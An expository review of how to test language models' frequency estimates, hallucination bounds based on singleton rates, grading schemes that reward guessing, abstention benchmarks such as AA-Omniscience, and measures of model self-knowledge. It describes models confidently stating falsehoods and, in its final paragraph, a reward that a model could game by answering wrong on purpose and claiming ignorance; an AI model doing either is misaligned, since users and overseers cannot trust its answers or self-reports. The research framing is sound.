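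The models had poor knowledge of the true rates, and mention counts explain only part of their errors. For race, the group the models ranked highest was often not the one mentioned most. Pythia and Mamba ranked Hispanic people second from the bottom for nearly every disease, but Indigenous people had the second-fewest mentions for 86 of the 89 diseases. For gender, larger models followed the counts less closely than smaller ones did.

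The comparison with true rates also has a problem. "Diabetes patients are usually white" describes who the patients are, which depends on the size of each group, whereas the survey data give the rate within each group. White people make up about 58% of the American population and Native Americans about 0.7%, so a disease twice as common among Native Americans as among white people would still have more than 40 white patients for each Native American patient. A model that ranked white people first could therefore be right about the sentence but wrong by Chen and colleagues' measure.

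*Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) came closer to comparing equivalent quantities. For 18 diseases, it compared mentions in a 1.2-trillion-token collection of training text with the real distribution of patients and with the patients GPT-4 invented when asked to write a case. Terms for Black people made up 46% of the racial terms near disease names, although Black people are 12% of the population. Some of those terms may refer to the color rather than to people. Writers also tend to specify a patient's race when the patient isn't white, as in Gordon and Van Durme's example of the man with one leg.

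The demographics of GPT-4's invented patients differed from those of real patients even more than the text's did. Black patients were somewhat overrepresented in the text on hypertension and greatly overrepresented in GPT-4's cases. For tuberculosis, the text mentioned Hispanic people too rarely, but GPT-4 made too many of its patients Hispanic. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a strong association from a small part of its training text. A few sentences stating that a disease is more common in some group could outweigh thousands of passing mentions, so a tester should count explicit statements about frequency separately.

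Web text can reverse which of two medical terms is more common. Doctors write "EOMI" when a patient's eyes move normally and "GBM" for glioblastoma, a brain tumor. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) reports that EOMI appears 179,351 times in a set of hospital discharge notes and GBM 1,824 times. In Dolma, an open collection of training text, about 875 documents use EOMI in this sense and about 204,000 use GBM.

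None of these studies asked a model current in late 2026 to state a frequency. Searches found no tests from 2025 or 2026 that compare a current model's stated frequencies with both mention counts and true rates. The closest recent work, *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), instead had four small open-weight models describe their internal states in words. It found that errors about color became more likely as the imbalance in training frequency grew. But the imbalance alone predicted wrong answers poorly, with a discrimination score of 0.58 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing.

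Benchmarks of cognitive bias don't measure whether written sources distorted a model's estimate either. Several, including *CogBias* (2026), test for the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) does this by adding a recent example to the prompt and measuring how much the estimate changes. That shows the influence of the prompt, which may be quite different from the influence of ten thousand news stories in the training data.

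### Comparing the estimate with both counts

A tester can fill this gap for a particular model with three numbers per event: the model's estimate p, the true rate q, and the number of mentions m.

1. Choose at least 30 events of one kind in one population and period, such as causes of death in the United States in a single year. Include dull events as well as dramatic ones.
2. Ask for each frequency in a new conversation with web search off, as "1 in N" or as a number of cases.
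3. Count the mentions of each event in an open collection of training text. Read a sample of the hits and reduce the count by the share that are about something else. Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o judge up to 500 documents per term, and Acisu had to exclude golf from the search for "stroke".
4. Fit this equation to all the events at once:

log<sub>10</sub>(p) = a + t log<sub>10</sub>(q) + s log<sub>10</sub>(m)

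Here t measures how closely the estimates follow the true rates when mentions stay the same, and s measures how closely they follow mentions when the true rate stays the same. The constant a accounts for the difference in units and any error that affects every estimate equally.

| t | s | What the estimates follow |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 0 | The true rates |
| Near 0 | Near 1 | The mention counts |
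| In between | In between | Both, so the model has corrected part of the bias |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | Neither, so the model gives similar answers for everything |

Checking only whether the model overestimates the events that get too much coverage would be simpler but can be very misleading. Suppose a model answers "1,000 deaths" for every cause. It overestimates terrorism by a factor of about 60 and underestimates heart disease by a factor of nearly 700. Those errors match the pattern of newspaper coverage, even though the model's answers depend on neither mentions nor true rates. Using the equation would reveal this, because both t and s would be zero.

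Partial correction does much less for rare events than for common ones. A model whose estimates fall halfway between the true shares and the New York Times coverage on a logarithmic scale would put heart disease at about a third of its real level. It would report about 2,200 deaths from terrorism instead of 16.

To check the equation, the tester can pick two events with nearly the same true count but very different fame and see which gets the higher estimate. Terrorism and lightning make a good pair for 2023, with 16 American deaths from terrorism and 14 or 18 from lightning, depending on the source. One pair proves little, since the model may have memorized the lightning total or may use a broader definition of terrorism. Ten pairs can give stronger evidence, because if fame had no influence, the more famous event would get the higher estimate in all ten only about once in a thousand tests.

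Asking in several languages gives another clue, because the true American rate doesn't depend on the language of the question and so can't explain a change in the answer. Chen and colleagues found that the Llama and Mistral models leaned toward women when the sentences were in Chinese and toward men when they were in French. The Qwen models favored Asian people in Chinese and English and Black people in Spanish and French. Differences in translation may account for some of these shifts.

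Testers without access to a suitable text collection could try asking the model how often people write about each event. In *On Fact and Frequency* (2025), three models rated from 0 to 100 how often people make statements of a given type, and the ratings helped predict how the models classified the statements in a fact-checking task. Asking the model is a much weaker method than counting, so testers should compare a few of the ratings with real counts before using them.

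### When frequency and fame go together

The procedure works only if some events are common but obscure, or rare but famous. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) illustrates why. Models in that study had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They tended to be right when word frequency favored the correct answer and made more mistakes when it didn't. If frequency had favored the correct answer on every item, the models would have looked as if they understood the sentences.

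The same happens with frequency estimates if writers mention events roughly in proportion to how often they occur. A model that follows mentions then gives the same answers as one that follows true rates. Let r be the correlation between log<sub>10</sub>(q) and log<sub>10</sub>(m) across the chosen events. The number of events needed to estimate t and s with a given precision grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − r²). The tester needs about five times as many events at r = 0.9 as with no correlation, and about fifty times as many at r = 0.99. Choosing events with a weaker correlation usually takes less work than adding more events.

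Agencies and journalists publish more statistics about famous risks, so a model may be accurate about plane crashes because the official number appeared many times in its training data. Its errors on obscure events could reflect missing information rather than a bias toward dramatic events. Asking about famous events within subgroups that have no published statistics helps distinguish these explanations.

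A large s also doesn't prove that the model learned its estimates from how often texts mention each event. People overestimate dramatic causes of death too, and the model could have learned their mistaken estimates directly from what they wrote. For commercial models, the tester also has to assume that an open text collection resembles the secret one the developer used. Testers could get stronger evidence by training two copies of a small model on texts that contain the same facts, with some events mentioned more often in one copy's texts, and then comparing the copies' estimates.

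Even without knowing the cause, a tester can use a well-measured pattern to adjust new estimates. Rearranging the equation gives

log<sub>10</sub>(q) = (log<sub>10</sub>(p) − a − s log<sub>10</sub>(m)) / t

The new events must resemble the ones used to fit the equation. Also, t must not be small, because dividing by t magnifies every other error. If t is 0.5 and a model's answer is off by a factor of 3 for unrelated reasons, the adjusted rate is off by a factor of 9.

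## Checking how rare a fact is in the training data

A model can also get a fact wrong because its training text barely mentions it. Newspapers wrote about terrorism often in 2023, but perhaps only one obituary gave the birthday of a retired schoolteacher in Ohio. A model that was not trained on the obituary cannot work out the date.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic facts, which follow a rule. A model can judge that 17 is less than 124,398 without having seen that pair of numbers, because it has learned how numbers are ordered. Birthdays follow no such rule, so someone who hasn't seen the date has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only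 if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

These answers were hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Frequencies are less arbitrary than birthdays. A model that has learned the ten-year average of 20 lightning deaths a year can make a good guess for a year missing from its training data, but it can't guess a victim's name. The theory below therefore applies more directly to reports of particular events and their details than to rates.

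### Estimating what the text leaves out

A fact that appears exactly once in the training data is a singleton. Singletons are useful because they indicate how many facts the data missed. Suppose a collection has 20 documents, each giving one person's birthday:

| Person | Documents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 6 |
| Marie Curie | 4 |
| Charles Darwin | 3 |
| Ada Lovelace | 2 |
| Five people with one obituary each | 5 |

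Five of the 20 documents contain a singleton, so the Good–Turing estimate is 5/20. This means there is about a 25% chance that the next document will give the birthday of somebody new. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

We can see why this works by removing one document at random and checking whether the other 19 mention the same person. They won't if the removed document was one of the five obituaries, which happens 25% of the time. The next document should have about the same chance of mentioning someone who isn't in the 20.

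The estimate uses the singletons' share of documents, not their share of people. Five of the nine people (56%) are singletons, but they account for 25% of the documents.

### The Kalai–Vempala bound

Kalai and Vempala connected this estimate to hallucination. A model that imitates the collection well should state birthdays for people whose birthdays aren't in the collection about as often as new documents would, or 25% of the time. It can only guess these dates, so nearly all of them will be wrong. At least about 25% of its statements should therefore be false.

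In symbols, with probability at least 1 − δ:

g(H) ≥ MF − Mis(g, p) − 3e<sup>−s</sup>/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| g(H) | Share of the model's statements that are false |
| MF | Share of the n training documents whose fact appears in no other document |
| Mis(g, p) | Miscalibration, from 0 to 1 |
| 3e<sup>−s</sup>/δ | Mainly an allowance for new statements that happen to be true; e<sup>−s</sup> is the largest possible ratio of true statements to false ones |
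| √(6 ln(6/δ) / n) | Allowance for chance error in the Good–Turing estimate |

Calibration here concerns how often a model produces a statement, not how confident it claims to be. The miscalibration measure, Mis(g, p), sorts all possible statements into groups by how likely the model is to produce them, then compares the model's probability for each statement with the average frequency of its group in real text. Its value is the share of the model's probability that would have to move to make the two agree.

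The proof needs several assumptions:

- The training documents are independent draws from a source that doesn't change.
- Each document contains at most one fact, and all of the facts are true.
- The model writes without a prompt.
- False statements outnumber true ones by at least e<sup>s</sup> to 1.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the source.

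Kalai and Vempala relax the last assumption. If some unseen statements are up to r times as likely to be true as the average, and up to r times as frequent, the third correction becomes 3re<sup>−s</sup>/δ. If they assume nothing about frequency, it becomes 3rne<sup>−s</sup>/δ, which is tiny only if false statements outnumber true ones by far more than n to 1.

For 99% confidence and a million documents, the allowance for chance error is 0.6 percentage points. The allowance for lucky truths is 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. That is negligible for Kalai and Vempala's main example, sentences about who ate what, where, when and why, because the number of false combinations is enormous. But each person has one true birthday and only 364 false ones, so the allowance for birthdays is 300/364, or 82 percentage points. The 2024 bound therefore guarantees nothing about birthdays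 at 99% confidence unless more than 82% of the documents contain singletons.

The bound can't be made much stronger in general. Kalai and Vempala describe an artificial model that stores every fact in its training data and, with probability MF, outputs a random unseen statement. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its rate of false statements is no higher than MF.

### If 20% of birthday facts are singletons

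The 2025 version handles birthdays much better. It also adds prompts and lets both the training text and the model answer "I don't know". Each question has one correct answer, which is equally likely to be any of the possible answers and is unrelated to the answers to other questions. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With probability at least 99%:

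error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − m

E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, m, is a weaker measure of miscalibration. It takes the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/E and compares how often the model produces them with how often they appear in the training text.

The proof uses the model as a classifier that accepts any answer the model gives a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid and false answers. When a birthday is missing from the training data, the classifier can do no better than being wrong half the time. Doubling that error means the model's overall error rate is at least about the share of birthdays missing from the training data.

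With a singleton rate of 20%, the guarantee depends heavily on the amount of data:

| Training examples | Lowest possible error rate for a calibrated model (m = 0) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | No guarantee |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% |

Kalai and colleagues approximate this with a rule. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has had no post-training should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. They also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum, with an error rate no higher than 20.0% given a billion examples.

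The rule uses singletons to estimate how many people's birthdays are missing from the training data. It does not predict that models get the singletons themselves wrong. The model with the 20.0% error rate remembers every birthday it has read, including those it read once, and makes errors only on people whose birthdays it never saw. The 20% is an average over questions asked as often as they come up in the training text. A tester who asked only about celebrities might find almost no errors, while one who asked only about people missing from the data would find nearly every date wrong.

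### Why the theorems don't make hallucination inevitable

Kalai and Vempala warn against reading the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* as a proof that every language model has to state falsehoods. The 2025 paper says that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models before post-training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about that paper, explains that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

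A model that repeats the birthdays it has read and says "I don't know" to every other question never makes an error. With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the bound requires m to be at least 0.189, so the model must be badly miscalibrated. But this only means that it says "I don't know" more often than that answer appears in its training text, which is what a user would want.

Adding more "I don't know" answers to the training text wouldn't solve the problem by itself. A calibrated model would learn to decline about as often as the text does, but it would still make up dates the rest of the time.

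A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because the theorems give only a minimum error rate. Publishers, authors and libraries list most books and articles many times, so few references should be singletons, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models may lack the capacity to store so many titles. Models also make errors unrelated to missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as 2 or 3 in ten attempts, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts letters reliably.

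Giving up calibration isn't enough to avoid hallucination if the model keeps producing new statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study the share of a model's output that doesn't appear in its training data, which they call the innovation rate, g(U). They keep most of the 2024 assumptions but don't require calibration. With probability at least 1 − δ:

g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K / (δ|U|))

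K is the largest possible number of true statements, and |U| is the number of statements, true or false, that are not in the training data. If K is one ten-thousandth of |U|, then with 99% confidence at least 99% of the model's new statements are false. The model that repeats known birthdays and otherwise declines to answer avoids these errors because its innovation rate is zero, meaning it makes no new statements.

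This result relies on the doubtful assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that under the 2024 assumptions almost none of what a model produces could be a discovery. In their version, the training data make some unseen statements more plausible than others. If each of these more plausible statements has a 10% to 50% chance of being true, the model will produce, on average, between one and nine false statements for each true one.

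Many questions about frequency are closer to this version, because counts from earlier years rule out most possible answers.

### What happened when researchers varied the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared. They began with film facts, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They trained very simple models on 10,000 facts at a time. These models choose each item based only on the one before it. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%.

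This fits the bound, because miscalibration rose too. But a tester who used the singleton rate to forecast how often the models hallucinated would have predicted about twice the actual rate.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. T5-Small learned faster and hallucinated less when the training data had fewer singletons. They also deliberately miscalibrated the model by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in training. At a singleton rate of about 28%, this cut hallucination by roughly 40%.

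The 40% figure probably doesn't apply to current chat models. Miao and Kearns tested two versions of GPT-2, whose basic design is closer to that of current chat models. Repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, repeating them early reduced it by 8% to 10%, and doing both made little difference.

The reduction also applies only to biographies the model generated without being asked about a particular person. T5-Small's accuracy on questions about named people stayed about the same. The repetition seems to have made the model write more about people whose facts it had already learned, which doesn't help someone who asks about a person whose facts it hasn't learned.

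Das and Srivastava's own test is weaker evidence. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that innovation and hallucination rates rose together. But they counted an output as a hallucination if it couldn't pass for a review, which has little to do with whether a statement is true.

Uzunoglu and colleagues used larger models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B. In one task, the models had to propose a material's formula from its elements and properties. The training data came from a November 2024 version of a materials database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. The models identified more new materials when the singleton rate was higher, meaning that a larger share of the training examples had a combination of elements that appeared only once. For gpt-oss-20b, this trend remained when every training set had the same number of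 combinations, so variety alone doesn't explain it. On unseen materials from the 2024 version, correct and false proposals both became more common as the singleton rate rose. A high singleton rate therefore suggests that much remains unseen, but some of a model's output about the unseen part can be true.

### Measuring the singleton rate

A tester with access to an open collection of training text can estimate the singleton rate for one type of fact:

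1. Pick 400 documents at random from those that state a fact of this type, such as a birthday.
2. Search the whole collection for other documents that state the same fact in any wording. Ignore exact copies, since developers usually try to remove duplicates before training.
3. Divide the number of documents with no match by 400.

If 80 of the 400 documents have no match, the singleton rate is 20%, with a margin of about 4 percentage points. The search has to cover the whole collection, because almost every person would appear only once among the 400 documents alone, and the rate would seem close to 100%.

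The result describes a type of fact, so to judge a single answer, the tester can count how many training documents state the fact. If none do, and no pattern would let the model infer it, a precise answer is probably a guess. If hundreds do, the model had plenty of chances to learn it but may still have failed to.

### Why models still guess after post-training

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about unseen birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because developers judge models by tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than an abstention. A model that guesses 3,650 unknown birthdays will get about ten right and outscore a model that declines to answer. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025,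 nine used right-or-wrong grading, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for "I don't know".

The updated version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

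Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points.

They tried this on four models with a simple precaution against hallucination. Each model answered a question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The table shows average scores per question:

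| Model | Usual grading: one answer | Usual grading: with precaution | Stated 1-point penalty: one answer | Stated 1-point penalty: with precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The precaution lowered all four models' scores under the usual grading and raised them under the penalty, whether or not the question mentioned the penalty.

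The experiment supports the claim that common tests penalize caution, but not the larger claim that these tests are why hallucination persists. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models under different grading rules. Some developers already count wrong answers against a model, as Anthropic does with its net score, and their models still make errors. The people who rate answers during post-training may also prefer confident ones, as Steyvers and Peters suggest, and new benchmark rules wouldn't change that. Another limitation, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

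A stated penalty also works only if the model can tell how likely it is to be right. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, all four models scored below zero without the precaution when each error lost them 3 or 9 points, even though the instructions included the penalty. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

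## Testing whether a model knows what it knows

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test by Anthropic of whether models can tell which of their answers are likely to be wrong. The test used four models, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

In one experiment, researchers asked a model a question, then showed it the question again with its own answer as a proposed answer and had it choose "True" or "False". They used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. When the proposed answers came from multiple-choice tests instead, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Its own answers were harder for it to judge. Without worked examples in the prompt, its confidence was typically close to 50%. Adding examples improved its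 calibration more than its discrimination.

Another experiment tested whether a model could predict its success before answering. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained an extra output to predict the share it would get right. The table gives the probability that a question the model could answer got a higher prediction than one it couldn't, so 0.5 is guessing:

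| Task | Predictor trained on trivia only | Predictor trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python code | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Math word problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia-trained predictor was good at separating arithmetic problems the model could solve from those it couldn't, but on stories it did not do much better than chance. It was also often badly calibrated on new tasks, usually because its predictions were too low. A tester therefore can't assume that a model that predicts its own accuracy well on trivia will do so on other tasks.

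Kadavath and colleagues also recognized that the predictor might have learned which questions are hard for any model, rather than what this model knew. They compared two models of similar ability that were trained on different text. Each was only somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. Later studies have examined the same question with many more models.

### Letting the model decline

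The most direct test lets a model say "I don't know" and counts how often it does that instead of giving a wrong answer. The best-known current example is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A program generated the questions from authoritative sources, and the company tried them on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard enough. The models have no web search, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident.

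Another model grades the answers as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. For the heating value of coal coke, "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of right, partly right, wrong and declined questions, the two main results are

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't answer correctly.

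In November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% right and a net score of 67. This comparison probably understates the improvement, because in October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

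In the published results, Fable 5.2 got 79% of questions right and had a net score of 67, so it got about 12% wrong and declined or got partly right the other 9%. Wrong answers therefore made up about 57% of the questions it didn't get right (12 out of 21), which is its hallucination rate. Because the published figures are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the old questions correctly, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. Its predecessor, Fable 5, answered 65.4% correctly, with a rate of 63.6%. The same arithmetic gives both models a net score of 43.4, consistent with the company's description of their scores as level.

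| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026, new questions | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |

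The leading model in December 2026 gave far fewer wrong answers than the leading model a year earlier, but it had a higher hallucination rate. Most of the improvement in net score seems to have come from knowing more rather than from judging better when to decline to answer. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the questions a stronger model still misses may be the ones where it is hardest to notice an error.

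A high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model misjudges how likely its answers are to be right. The net score gives one point for a right answer and takes off one for a wrong answer, so by the rule Kalai and colleagues describe, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A model that estimated its chances perfectly and answered to maximize its score would still get some answers wrong.

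A low hallucination rate is just as easy to misread, because a model can get one by declining almost every question. The lowest rate in December 2026 was 4%, from Gemini 4 Carbon, and the third lowest was 8%, from LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score was no higher than the third-placed entry's 64, so it got at most about 66% of the questions right. If it got 60% right, and so 1.6% wrong, Fable 5.2 would give 19 more right answers per hundred questions and about 10 more wrong ones. Fable 5.2 would then be the better choice only if one wrong answer did less harm than about 1.8 right answers did good.

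These scores also measure a product, which may use more than one model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's software passed about 8% of tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 because they raised safety concerns. Most of these were scientific questions. Fable 5.2 also ran with such a fallback, so another model may have given some of its answers.

### Hits, false alarms and the area under the curve

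Each decision to answer or decline shows only whether the model's confidence reached some cutoff. To test discrimination at every cutoff, a tester makes the model answer all the questions and state its confidence in each answer. In the terms of signal detection theory, a hit is a right answer with confidence at or above the cutoff, and a false alarm is a wrong answer with confidence at or above it.

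Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong, and always states a confidence of 50%, 70% or 90%:

| Cutoff | Right answers that reach it | Hit rate | Wrong answers that reach it | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 of 60 | 50% | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| 70% | 48 of 60 | 80% | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| 50% | 60 of 60 | 100% | 40 of 40 | 100% |

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each cutoff, starting from zero for both, gives a curve. The area under it, here 0.76, is the measure of discrimination that Steyvers and Peters describe. Researchers call it the type 2 area under the curve because it concerns judgments about answers rather than the answers themselves.

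The area has a weakness when tasks differ in difficulty. Take a task with two possible responses, such as deciding whether somebody has deleted a "the" from a sentence. In this task, a hit is noticing a real deletion and a false alarm is reporting one that didn't happen. The standard measure of skill is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model with an 84% hit rate and a 16% false-alarm rate has a d′ of about 2.

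Errors are easier to doubt afterwards on an easy task, where they mostly come from weak evidence, than on a hard task, where right answers rest on weak evidence too. In the standard version of the theory, an unbiased judge who uses all the evidence perfectly gets a type 2 area of about 0.66 when d′ is 1 and about 0.90 when d′ is 3. A tester looking only at the area would think the judge's self-knowledge had improved, though it is perfect in both cases.

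Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that a perfect judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If a model's d′ is 2 but its ratings are only as informative as those of a perfect judge with a d′ of 1.3, its meta-d′ is 1.3. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′, 0.65, shows how much of the available evidence its confidence ratings reflect.

Servajean and Servajean (2026) calculated this ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Medium in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" was missing. Each task had 10,000 to 20,000 sentences. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models used much, but not all, of their evidence. The area under the curve mostly followed task difficulty. In one comparison, it was higher for DeepSeek on the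 positive-or-negative task than for Mistral on the speech-or-writing task, while the ratio was higher for Mistral.

Meta-d′ requires questions with two possible responses, so it doesn't work for most questions about rare events, such as "How many people did lightning kill in 2025?" Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, ran into this problem with 224,000 answers to open questions from four small models. An earlier version of the study applied meta-d′ anyway by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two responses, which puts the ratio near 1 whatever the model does. The July 2026 version instead measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once the tester knows the model's confidence.

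Cacioli measured confidence as the average probability of the words in each answer. This measure removed between 15% and 30% of the uncertainty on trivia questions. Gemma-2 was the most accurate model, but its confidence was the least informative. When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of each model's answers, Gemma-2's accuracy rose from 62.7% to 80.1%, while that of the base version of Llama-3 rose from 47.8% to 74.0%. Models whose confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones gained more from abstaining, but Gemma-2 still ended up more accurate than Llama-3 because it had started well ahead.

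Marking errors in the earlier versions exaggerated a finding that less accurate models had more informative confidence. A check of 1,200 answers by hand showed that the automatic marker had rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, often because the right name was inside a longer sentence. With better marking, the pattern weakened on one set of questions and vanished on the other. Testers should therefore mark a sample of every model's answers by hand, since a marker that rejects more of one model's right answers can make models appear to differ in self-knowledge when they don't.

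### What stated confidence is worth

Users of commercial models usually see only the confidence that a model states. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked 33 models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 on 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions. The type 2 area ranged from 0.498, about chance, for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. A model can also score well above chance overall but no better than chance in one subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.712 overall, 0.889 on applied and professional questions, and 0.485 on natural science.

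Results from one way of asking may not carry over to another. Twenty of these models also took a test in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Their ranking on that test did not correlate with their ranking in the atlas, but the two differed in their questions as well as their format.

A newer model can have a higher area without being less confident when it is wrong. The area rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, mainly because the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions on which the older one had been confidently wrong. On the 32 questions that only the newer model got wrong, its average confidence was still 91%. By contrast, average confidence fell from 89% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 81% for Opus 4.5 on the confident errors they shared.

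Even recent models' confidence can be nearly useless for judging whether their answers to unfamiliar tasks are right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to identify a teenager's writing and say how sure they were. Their confidence was a better indicator of which model was answering than of whether the answer was right. Claude Fable 5's confidence had a correlation of only 0.12 with being right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when wrong. DeepSeek V4 gave almost the same confidence every time, averaging 88%.

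Models are also more confident in an answer when it is their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared a model's confidence in its own answers with its confidence in the same answers when a user supplied them. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user but as high as 60% when it came from the model. A tester can check for this by starting a new conversation and presenting the model's answer as somebody else's.

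### Training a model to report what it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to improve self-knowledge directly. They asked models a trivia question in one conversation and, in a separate one, whether they knew the answer. A hit was a "yes" on a question that the model got right, and a false alarm was a "yes" on one that it got wrong. They then applied the d′ formula to these two rates. The rates in this table follow from the percentages they published:

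| Model | Trivia questions right | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 36% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 51% | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

GPT-5.2 claimed to know 77% of the answers that it got wrong. Counting how often a model's "yes" or "no" was correct would have hidden this. Gemini 3 Flash's self-reports were correct 91% of the time, but given its accuracy, saying "yes" to everything would have been correct 93% of the time.

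The training method makes many copies of a model with small random changes to its parameters, asks each copy both kinds of question, and shifts the model toward the copies with the highest rewards. A copy that claims to know the answer gets two points if its answer is right and none if it is wrong. A copy that says it doesn't know gets one point either way. Without credit for right answers, a model could earn full marks by giving wrong answers on purpose and saying it didn't know.

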